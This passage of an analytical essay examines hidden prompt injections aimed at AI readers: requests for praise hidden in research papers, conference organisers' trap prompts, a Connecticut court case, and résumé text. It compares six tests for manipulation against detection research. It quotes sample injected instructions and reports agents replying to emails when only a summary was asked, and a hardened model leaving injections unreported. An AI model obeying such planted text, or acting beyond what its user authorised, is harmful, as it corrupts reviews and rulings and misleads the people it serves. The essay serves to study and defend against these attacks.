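The Fraud Act 2006 removed the problem by focusing on what the defendant does, so the prosecution doesn't have to show that the lie worked. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain money or property, or to cause someone else a loss or the risk of one. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it is or might be. Under section 2(5), a person can make a representation by submitting it to a system or device designed to receive or respond to communications, "with or without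 human intervention".

If a seller hid an invented clinical study on a web page to make shopping agents recommend his pills, that would look like a false representation made for gain, just as it would if the study were visible. Hiding an accurate price would not be an offence. A bare order to recommend the pills is harder to classify because it doesn't state any fact. A prosecutor might argue that it falsely implies that the order comes from someone entitled to give it, but that argument would be weak. The Act is therefore better suited to hidden lies than to hidden commands, although security writers worry more about the commands.

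### Requests for praise in research papers

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions to AI systems in 17 preprints on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, the papers were mostly in computer science, and their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions, in white or tiny type, included requests for "a positive review only". They targeted reviewers who give a paper to a chatbot and submit its answer as their own review, often against the rules.

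In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 such papers and sorted them by the wording of their hidden prompts. Ten asked for a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three dictated an outline for the whole review, with four major strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention, such as figure formatting. This version is the most cunning because a review with some criticism looks more honest than pure praise.

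Lin could find only papers that still had the prompt in a public version, so the true number is probably higher. It's unclear how well the prompts worked. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in his own test, hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked for a negative review.

Some of the authors said they were trying to catch cheats. A co-author at Waseda University in Japan told Nikkei that the prompt was a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Another author gave a fuller defence in *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), an interview by the computer scientist Nil Mamano on the Blog of the APA. This author believed that an AI-written review had got an earlier paper rejected, and that the editors had done nothing about it. The author compared hiding a prompt to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch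 a colleague who keeps stealing it, since nothing happens unless someone breaks the rules.

The hot sauce comparison doesn't work very well. Hot sauce hurts the thief and gives him away, but a hidden request for praise neither hurts nor exposes a reviewer who uses a chatbot. The reviewer gets a plausible favourable review and may never know that anything was wrong. The author benefits at the expense of competitors who hid nothing. Lin points out that a real trap would ask for something of no use to the author, such as a review of a completely different paper.

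Mamano suggested a similar idea to his interviewee, a prompt asking for a risotto recipe. The author said that this might have been safer in hindsight, but that a reviewer would notice the recipe and work around it. That objection is fair for recipes but doesn't apply to every neutral prompt. An instruction to cite a made-up paper could identify a chatbot's work without alerting the reviewer or improving the verdict.

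Lin classifies the hidden prompts as a questionable research practice because they are both concealed and self-serving, so he treats concealment as only part of the fault. He does not accuse the researchers of fraud. Many of the prompts were nearly identical, which suggests to him that researchers copied them from one another without much thought.

Conferences were harsher. The organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, added a statement to its *Publication Ethics* page on 11 July 2025, calling a hidden prompt scientific misconduct if its author intended it to obtain a favourable review. They rejected the excuse that reviewers weren't supposed to use AI, arguing that offering a reviewer a bribe is wrong even though reviewers aren't supposed to accept bribes. They had found a handful of cases among accepted papers, but let those papers stand because the conference was about a week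 away. Another conference rejected a paper by Mamano's interviewee for misconduct, although its policies hadn't explicitly mentioned hidden prompts.

ICLR, another machine-learning conference, treats hiding prompts in papers as collusion. Under its 2026 rules, if a hidden prompt produces a positive review, the author has asked for a good review and received one, and both author and reviewer are responsible. If the prompt fails, the author has still attempted collusion. Collusion normally requires two people to agree, and a reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot hasn't knowingly agreed to anything. The organisers address this by holding reviewers responsible for whatever their AI system writes.

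By 2026, ICML's definition of prompt injection no longer required the text to be hidden. Its *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any prompt injection by authors and defines it as specially crafted text inserted into a paper "with the intention to manipulate LLMs". An author who printed the request for praise in ordinary black type would also break this rule. ICML can reject everything the author has submitted, and co-authors who didn't know about the prompt are not exempt. The definition leaves "manipulate" unexplained, so it can't settle what manipulation is, but the organisers evidently thought they could recognise it whether or not the text was hidden.

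### The organisers' own hidden prompts

In its 2025 statement, ICML made an exception for hidden prompts intended to detect whether reviewers were using AI. The following year, the organisers hid such prompts in every paper they sent out for review.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked. Some reviewers had agreed not to use AI, while others could use it to help them understand papers and polish their writing. The organisers built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models complied more than 80% of the time.

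The random draw protects honest reviewers. Suppose someone writes a review without AI, and it happens to contain $k$ of the dictionary's $N$ phrases. The chance that both phrases drawn for that paper are among them is

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

With $k = 10$ and $N = 170{,}000$, this is about 3 in a billion. The conference had roughly 80,000 reviews, so even if every review contained ten of the phrases, the chance of any false match would be about 1 in 4,000. For the reviewers who had agreed to use no AI, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the chance of any wrong flag at 1 in 10,000. People also checked each match, in case a reviewer had noticed the instruction and was reporting it rather than following it.

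The method flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to use no AI. Of these, 398 were reviewing in connection with their own submissions, and the organisers rejected the 497 papers involved, about 2% of all submissions. The organisers' announcement at first linked those papers to all 506 reviewers, but they later corrected it. The organisers also removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

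By the visibility criterion, the organisers' prompts were nearly the same as the authors'. Both were instructions to an AI system, hidden from the reviewer in a PDF and meant to change a review without the reviewer noticing. Both also worked against the person using the chatbot. Yet an author's hidden prompt can get all of that author's papers rejected, while the organisers' prompts are official procedure. The difference is that the organisers asked for two harmless phrases, which did not affect the verdict, and used them to enforce a promise the reviewers had made.

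ICML was judging its own conduct, and not everyone approved when NeurIPS also hid instructions in papers. NeurIPS (2026) forbids reviewers to share submissions with AI systems it hasn't approved, and its organisers used the hidden instructions to catch reviewers who did. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who objected that the practice treats reviewers "as suspects" and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, replied that researchers at ICML had overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot.

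When Auer converted a NeurIPS submission from PDF to Word, as he sometimes does with papers, the hidden instruction became visible. He assumed that the authors had planted it and marked the paper for rejection. He withdrew the mark after finding a hidden prompt in a second paper and reading a discussion among other reviewers. He had in effect applied the visibility criterion, and it led him to blame the wrong people. He suspects that other reviewers made the same mistake and never corrected it. The organisers say they told reviewers who reported a prompt not to hold it against the paper.

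### Traps in homework

Teachers set the same kind of trap for students. Lin gives the example of an assignment with an instruction in white text to include the words "Frankenstein" and "banana". A student who pastes the whole assignment into a chatbot may hand in an essay containing those words. Lin sees the authors' hidden prompts as an extension of this contest between deception and detection, with the ethics reversed.

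But a blind student's screen reader will normally read the line aloud as part of the assignment, with nothing to mark it as a trap. If she follows the instruction and mentions a banana, the teacher has what looks like proof that she cheated. A sighted student who copies the assignment into a plain-text editor could make the same mistake.

The calculation that protected ICML's reviewers doesn't protect these students, because it covers people who use the phrases by coincidence, and the students would be using them because they had received the instruction. A blind reviewer for ICML could have heard the instruction too, if the organisers embedded it in a way that screen readers pick up. But an experienced reviewer would probably find it odd and report it, while a first-year student might follow it.

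A teacher who can edit the assignment's HTML could mark the line so that screen readers skip it. A chatbot given the extracted text would still receive the line, as Saxton's system received the one-pixel instruction on his bin page. The blind student would no longer hear the line, but the student with the plain-text editor would still see it, so the teacher would still need to ask about the banana before accusing anyone.

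### White text in a Connecticut court

On 6 August 2026, Judge Walter Spader Jr. of the Connecticut Superior Court sanctioned Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing Telling AI to Side*, Elliott had hidden instructions in white three-point type in a July filing. The instructions told any AI model reviewing the document to agree with him and to help reverse a clerk's refusal to enter a default against the other side. Someone at the court noticed an odd amount of white space in the filing.

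Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself. Elliott responded by hiding more text, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*. In one hidden line, filed on the morning of the hearing, he wrote that he hoped the court couldn't see it. Another filing had a hidden link to a *Nosferatu* video.

Judge Spader relied on the hiding in two separate ways, first as evidence. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes him as saying that Elliott was free to address the court's possible use of AI in plain words that everyone could see and answer. Because Elliott hid the instruction instead, Spader took the hiding as "evidence of its malicious purpose".

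Spader also thought that hiding text wronged the other side, whatever the purpose. A court filing is supposed to be a communication to both the judge and the opponent, so that the opponent can reply. He compared hidden text to *ex parte* contact, in which one party speaks to the judge without the other knowing, and to using an automated agent to contact a juror in secret. He objected even to the jokes, though he accepted that they were not attempts to influence a ruling. The law firm Alston & Bird reads the decision as holding that any hidden communication with a court is improper.

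That is the closest any of these authorities came to treating hiding as sufficient. But taken literally, it would cover far more than Spader can have meant. A scanned exhibit in a searchable PDF usually has an invisible layer of text behind each page image so that people can search it. People would call that text a secret message to the judge only if someone had changed it so that it no longer matched the image.

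Elliott said in his defence that he had been auditing the court. Some of its orders had consisted of the single word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. He told 404 Media that either the court used no AI and nobody would ever find the instruction, or an AI system would process it and so confirm that the court was using one.

The first half of this was wrong, since a person found the text. The second half was worse, because Elliott couldn't have told whether an AI system had followed the instruction or a judge had read the motion and agreed with it. Either would have led to a ruling in his favour. An instruction to include an unusual phrase, like the one in ICML's test, would have answered his question without affecting the outcome. Spader didn't believe the explanation, and the further hidden messages can't have made it more convincing.

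The attempt's failure did not help Elliott either. Spader wrote that the court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the instruction had no effect on any ruling, but that "the wrong lies in the attempt". He compared it to a concealed lie, which is improper even if the intended victim never reads it. The metatag cases went the other way because trademark claims depend on whether customers are likely to be misled, and a tag that search engines ignore misleads none, whereas a court disciplining a litigant is judging his conduct. 404 Media later gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. It ruled against Elliott and, when asked, replied that it had noticed the hidden instruction and ignored it. One trial with one model is little evidence of what other systems would have done, which is a reason not to make the penalty depend on whether the instruction would have worked.

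Spader took away Elliott's right to file electronically and required him to bring paper copies to the clerk's office, but let the lawsuit continue and did not fine him. Elliott objected that somebody could still print text in very pale grey and wait for the court to scan it. He is probably right, though it would take more trouble.

The decision also relied on a case in Brazil from earlier in 2026, in which an AI system did process the filing. *Prompt Injection in a Brazilian Courtroom* recounts that the labour court's own system, Galileu, flagged hidden text in a document from the plaintiff's lawyers. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* describes the text as a demand for superficial scrutiny. The judge called it an act against the dignity of justice, imposed a fine of 10% of the claim's value, about $16,000,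 and notified the state bar. Both courts punished the attempt, although Elliott had no AI reader to influence.

### Hidden text in job applications

Job applicants were hiding text before researchers and litigants did. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, calls the hidden requests for praise in papers an obvious extension of hidden instructions in résumés. Alston & Bird says applicants routinely hide commands telling hiring software to advance them regardless of their qualifications, but it gives no figures.

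Rulings on hidden text in job applications are hard to find, perhaps because an employer who discovers it can reject the applicant. The earlier cases suggest that a judge would want to know what the text said. An applicant might hide an instruction to rank him first, a claim to a degree he doesn't have, or a list of skills he does have, copied from the job advertisement.

The false degree is the easiest of these to judge. If an applicant in England submitted it to get a salary, section 2(5) of the Fraud Act would prevent him from arguing that only a machine had read it. Making the text visible would not help him either. Jon Andrewes, who invented degrees to get senior posts in the health service, was convicted of fraud over lies that any interviewer could read. The instruction to rank the applicant first is closer to the requests for praise in research papers, because he is asking for a favourable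 decision regardless of merit. An employer could reasonably treat it as cheating even if the software ignored it.

The hidden list of real skills is different because the software would be right to conclude that the applicant has them, and he could have put the same list at the top of the page. He is still trying to influence the software in secret, and he may gain an advantage over equally qualified people who didn't think of it. Some recruiters would reject him for that.

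## Other tests for manipulation, applied to the same cases

An applicant's hidden list of real skills fails the visibility criterion, although it contains no lie and gives the hiring software no orders. Anyone who finds that result too harsh needs a different test. Five alternatives judge content by something other than whether people can see it:

- **Intent:** content is manipulative if its author planted it for an improper purpose, such as getting an undeserved recommendation.
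- **Instruction:** content is manipulative if it tells an AI system what to do instead of giving it information.
- **Parity:** content is manipulative if it makes the agent's version of a page differ in meaning from the person's version.
- **Disclosure:** content is manipulative if the user would reject its influence on learning of it.
- **Falsity:** content is manipulative if it is false or misleading.

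Security organisations have already partly stopped using visibility as a test. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the top entry in its list of risks for software built on language models, says that injections "do not need to be human-visible/readable" as long as the model processes them. The definition therefore covers both visible and invisible text. OWASP (2026) published a new edition in August, and according to a training company's summary, HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, the input's visibility on the page still doesn't matter.

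OWASP defines injection by its result, as input that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways. This definition is too broad to be a test for manipulation because it includes accidents. In one of OWASP's examples, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to detect applications written by AI, and an applicant who doesn't know about it triggers the detection by using a chatbot to improve a résumé. OWASP labels this an unintentional injection, although only the applicant acted unintentionally and the company planted the instruction on purpose.

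### What the author was trying to do

ICML's ethics rules and Google's spam policy both refer to intent, and the Connecticut judge relied on it too. The main advantage of an intent test is that it can distinguish between identical texts, such as an order to delete files that a researcher quotes in an article about attacks and the same order that a vandal plants on a web page.

Google's threat intelligence team used a version of this test in its search for injections. The Gemini model classified the intent of each suspicious passage and checked whether it fitted the surrounding document, and people reviewed the results. The team's "helpful guidance" category included an instruction from a site owner who wanted AI summaries to include some relevant context. The team considered this benign but said such an instruction could easily turn malicious if it added misinformation or sent users to someone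 else's site. The team therefore inferred the owner's purpose from what the instruction asked for, which would not distinguish an owner who sincerely believed something false from one who was lying.

Sometimes the words don't reveal their purpose. Khodayari and colleagues labelled their collection by hand and still couldn't determine the purpose of 17% of it. In other cases the purpose is mixed. Google found a site that lured AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. The owner probably wanted to keep scrapers away, but the page could also trap an agent working for an ordinary customer.

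The word "improper" causes more trouble than the guesswork. People who write alt text or structured data also intend to influence software, so a test that covered every such intention would flag nearly everything. Limiting the test to improper purposes requires agreement on which purposes are improper, and the NeurIPS organisers and some of their reviewers disagreed about hidden traps.

### Orders in other people's text

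The instruction test has the most technical research behind it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the strict version, that instructions in outside data "should never be followed". The best argument for this rule is that an agent's user and developer have the authority to tell it what to do, but a web page doesn't, whatever its author wants and whether or not people can see the text.

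Security writers may have this test in mind when they say "hidden". Anthropic describes prompt injections as "adversarial instructions hidden within the content that AI models process". An instruction can be hidden in that sense, buried among ordinary data, and still be visible on the page.

However, useful outside content often contains instructions. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that consults a grammar checker, which replies "use active voice for clarity". Many detectors would treat this reply as an attack because they look for any instruction. *AlignSentinel* instead sorts outside text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that support it, and text that does neither.

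Their detector uses the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token (a word or part of a word) draws on the others. For token $i$ of the outside text $x$ and token $j$ of the user's request $s$, the vector $\mathbf{z}_{i,j}$ lists the attention between them at every point where the model computes it. The simpler of two versions averages these vectors:

$$\bar{\mathbf{z}} = \frac{1}{|x| \cdot |s|}\sum_{i,j}\mathbf{z}_{i,j}$$

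Here $|x|$ and $|s|$ are the numbers of tokens. A classifier then assigns the text to one of the three classes, using the tendency of conflicting instructions to show weaker attention to the request. The method detected conflicting instructions substantially better than earlier detectors, but GPT-4o wrote the examples in the main benchmark, and real pages are messier.

Checking whether an instruction fits the user's task is a clear improvement, but an instruction can fit the task and still be manipulative. If a user asks for a good password manager, an instruction on a web page to recommend a particular one arguably fits that request.

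A model can also fail the user while resisting an injected instruction. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes between executing the instruction, processing it as data and ignoring it. Suppose a user asks for a translation of an email that contains an order to an AI system. A model that leaves out the order has resisted the attack but produced an incomplete translation, and a test that checks only whether the model obeyed would not detect the omission.

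### Persuasion without commands

The strict instruction test is also too narrow, because an attacker can succeed without giving an order. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls injection a kind of social engineering, the trickery that phishing emails use on people. Anthropic likewise trains Claude on malicious instructions designed to seem authoritative or urgent.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 attack written as a dull business email. The email referred to an earlier meeting, listed some follow-up tasks and claimed that the assistant had full authorization to process employee records. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI says that filters don't usually catch such messages, because detecting one becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

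Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, make the strongest case against the instruction test. In one of their examples, the sender of an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent has to find out whether the approval is real. If it ignores all such statements, it will also refuse legitimate refunds.

To test detectors on claims like this, the researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version included a claim that the assistant had authority to act, for example under a company policy, and the other was neutral. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. These scores are limited evidence against the detectors, which saw only the emails and not what the user had authorised. But this supports the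 researchers' main point, that some attacks can't be recognised from their text.

They also gave the emails to LLaMA-3.3-70B, which could send replies. When the user had asked only for a summary, it replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. The false claim of authority made little difference, because the model often overstepped its instructions anyway. SecAlign, a version trained to resist injections, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively. On a separate set of injected emails, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign reported only 54.6% of the injections to the user, compared with 89.8% for the original. It seems to have learned to ignore suspicious text when it should have reported it.

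Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian would replace the instruction test with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum, who also co-wrote *Online Manipulation*. The theory holds that whether information should flow depends on its sender, recipient, subject and type, and on the conditions under which it may be passed on. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five factors to an agent's actions. On their account, the refund email is an attack if it misstates one of these factors, for example by claiming an approval that nobody gave. Their test therefore depends on both what the user wants and whether a claim is true.

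### The agent's copy and the person's copy

Chen and colleagues, who built PARALLAX, point out that people who delegate reading to an agent assume it gets the page they would have seen. The parity test turns this assumption into a rule. Its great advantage is that nobody has to judge the author's motives or check the facts. Chen and colleagues mention a 2026 report of a defamatory biography that a site sent only to AI systems. The test would flag such a biography even if the person checking had never heard of its subject. It also passes good alt text, which tells the agent what the picture shows.

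When parity covers both cloaking and text hidden by styling, it is the same as the visibility criterion with an exemption for hidden text that repeats or describes what people can see. Like that criterion, it wrongly flags some harmless text, such as a true and useful technical detail that appears only in a page's metadata.

A test of whether two copies are the same also needs to tolerate some differences. PARALLAX reduces HTML and Markdown to their main text before comparing copies, so a change of format doesn't count. It sorts the remaining differences into forms such as shortened pages, substituted pages and refusals, and treats prerendering as acceptable. Refusals changed what agents told their users on most of the affected pages, but refusing to serve an agent is hardly manipulation.

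The most serious gap is that parity permits any lie told equally to people and agents.

### What the user would accept

The disclosure test is based on how the person making the decision would react if her agent told her what had shaped its recommendation. She would probably not mind an accurate price in structured data but object to a secret commission. Both are invisible on the page, so visibility can't explain her different reactions.

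OpenAI uses a similar test as a safeguard, though not as a definition of manipulation. It says dangerous actions and transfers of sensitive information "should not happen silently or without appropriate safeguards". Safe Url detects when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks her to confirm, or blocks the transfer. This tells her about the action but not about the text that prompted it. The safeguard also doesn't apply when a page only persuades the agent to recommend a bad supplement, because no information is transferred.

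It is hard to say how much the user would have to know. A user who saw three favourable reviews of the supplement might accept their influence, and object only after learning that one person wrote all three. A full disclosure would have to include that fact, which the agent may not know. Users also differ in whether they mind sponsored recommendations.

Sometimes the user's objection shouldn't count. A reviewer who promised not to use a chatbot would certainly reject a hidden instruction that exposes him, but his objection wouldn't show that the organisers wronged him. The test works best when the user is innocent, and nobody can tell that from the page alone.

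### False and misleading content

A false claim can mislead an agent's user wherever it appears on a page, and of the six tests, only the falsity test addresses this directly. It also has the most familiar legal basis. A shop can't defend citing an invented clinical study by saying that the claim was clearly visible.

In SearchGEO, Chen and colleagues (a different team from PARALLAX's) counted endorsements rather than obeyed instructions, because a model can reject a malicious instruction and still use fabricated evidence in its answer.

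A test for false or misleading content misses the most straightforward injections, because a command is neither true nor false. "Recommend acceptance" could corrupt a peer review without asserting anything. The test also misses accurate statements that someone chose because they exploit a bias, unless "misleading" covers them, which would make the test much harder to apply. And it flags honest mistakes, such as an out-of-date price, as manipulation.

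### Eight cases under six tests

In the table, "yes" means the content counts as manipulative under that test. For the two kinds of hidden text in research papers, the user is a reviewer who gives the paper to a chatbot.

| Case | Visibility | Intent | Instruction | Parity | Disclosure | Falsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden request for a good review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
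| Accurate alt text | Yes, for sighted people | No | No | No | No | No |
| Structured data with a true price | Yes | No | No | No, if the page shows the same price | No | No |
| Header forbidding AI training | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Labelled sponsored page sent only to agents | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes | Depends on the user and on whether she sees the label | Depends on its claims |
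| Visible fake consensus | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, if she learns the sources are fake | Yes |
| Open llms.txt file asking agents to recommend the site's product | Unclear | Disputed | Yes | No | Depends on what she asked for | No, if its claims are true |
| Conference organisers' hidden trap | Yes | No, according to the organisers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The alt text and the price are the easiest cases, and only the visibility test gets them wrong. But no test gives a convincing answer in every row.

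Every test except intent gives the same result for the request for a good review and the organisers' trap. Someone who condemns the authors and defends the organisers therefore has to rely on intent, or on something outside the table, such as the effect on the verdict or what the reviewers had promised. Nobody can tell what the reviewers had promised from the PDF's text or styling.

Fake consensus passes the visibility, instruction and parity tests, although it was one of the most effective methods in SearchGEO. A person and an agent see the same pages, and the pages contain no instructions. The problem is that their apparently independent sources have a single author.

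Whether the instruction test flags the header forbidding AI training depends on the test's wording. The strict version flags it because it plainly gives an order. Under the three classes in *AlignSentinel*, it would probably count as neutral for an agent comparing prices, because it neither helps nor hinders that task. A parity test that compares the server's responses would find no difference, because browsers receive the same header even though they don't display it.

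The labelled sponsored page fails the parity test only because the publisher left its content off the ordinary pages. A disclosure test better matches the user's complaint that she didn't know an advertiser had written part of her answer.

The llms.txt file is the least settled case, because whether a person would object to the same file can depend on what she asked the agent. If she asked what a company sells, she would expect the company's own account of its products. If she asked for an independent comparison, she wouldn't expect that, and might well object on learning that the top-ranked company had used its website to ask agents to favor it.

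### What software can check

Software can apply only the visibility and instruction tests to a page by itself, and for visibility it must also know how the agent reads pages. Detecting instructions is also hard. Khodayari and colleagues considered machine-learning detectors but found them too expensive to run on more than a billion pages, so they searched for fixed phrases instead.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adds that a detector may pick up the wording of an attack without showing whether the attack controls the model's response. The distinction matters when a developer is deciding whether to stop an agent, but less when someone is judging the page's author, since an attack that fails can still be an attempt to manipulate.

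Testing for parity requires a second copy of the page but no knowledge of anyone's motives. A scanner such as PARALLAX can do much of the comparison, but a person or another model must decide whether the differences in wording change the meaning.

Unlike a scanner, an agent knows what its user asked for, so it can check whether an instruction fits the task and perhaps guess whether she would accept an influence. But users' requests are often vague. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that agents were more vulnerable to requests beyond their remit when they had no history showing what the user normally allowed. When one message combined several requests, authorization for one carried over to another in up to 65% of cases.

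Checking whether a claim is false requires facts about the world. Some checks are easy, like comparing the price in the structured data with the price at checkout. For harder claims, SearchGEO suggests that an outside model could help. A model that didn't know whether there had been an attack rated the credibility of each answer from 0 to 1. Answers that recommended the invented product averaged 0.39, compared with 0.79 for the others. The models that had given the bad answers rated them about 0.31 higher than the outside model did, so an agent shouldn't be the only judge of its own answer. A lie about a real product would probably be harder to spot than praise for an invented one.

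Of these tests, intent is the least suited to automation. Google could use Gemini for a first guess at intent because most of the injections were crude, but people still checked the results. A careful author can write a planted claim exactly as an honest author would.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can solve this. An attacker can always supply a context that would make the requested action appropriate if it were true, and a policy that rejects such claims will also reject the true ones. The argument is informal, and it assumes that the agent can't verify the claim. An agent that could ask the department head about the refund would be better able to judge the request. Without such checks, attacks can be very effective. When the researchers let a program adapt its attacks to how an email assistant judges context, the success rate rose from under 1% to 96.7%.

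For this reason, some developers now focus on limiting what a deceived agent can do. HackerDNA quotes the leaders of OWASP's project as advising developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled". The new edition also cites Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents the worst thefts without anyone having to decide which content is manipulative. This helps much less when someone only wants advice, because an agent with no private data and no way to send email can still read three fake reviews and recommend the wrong pill.
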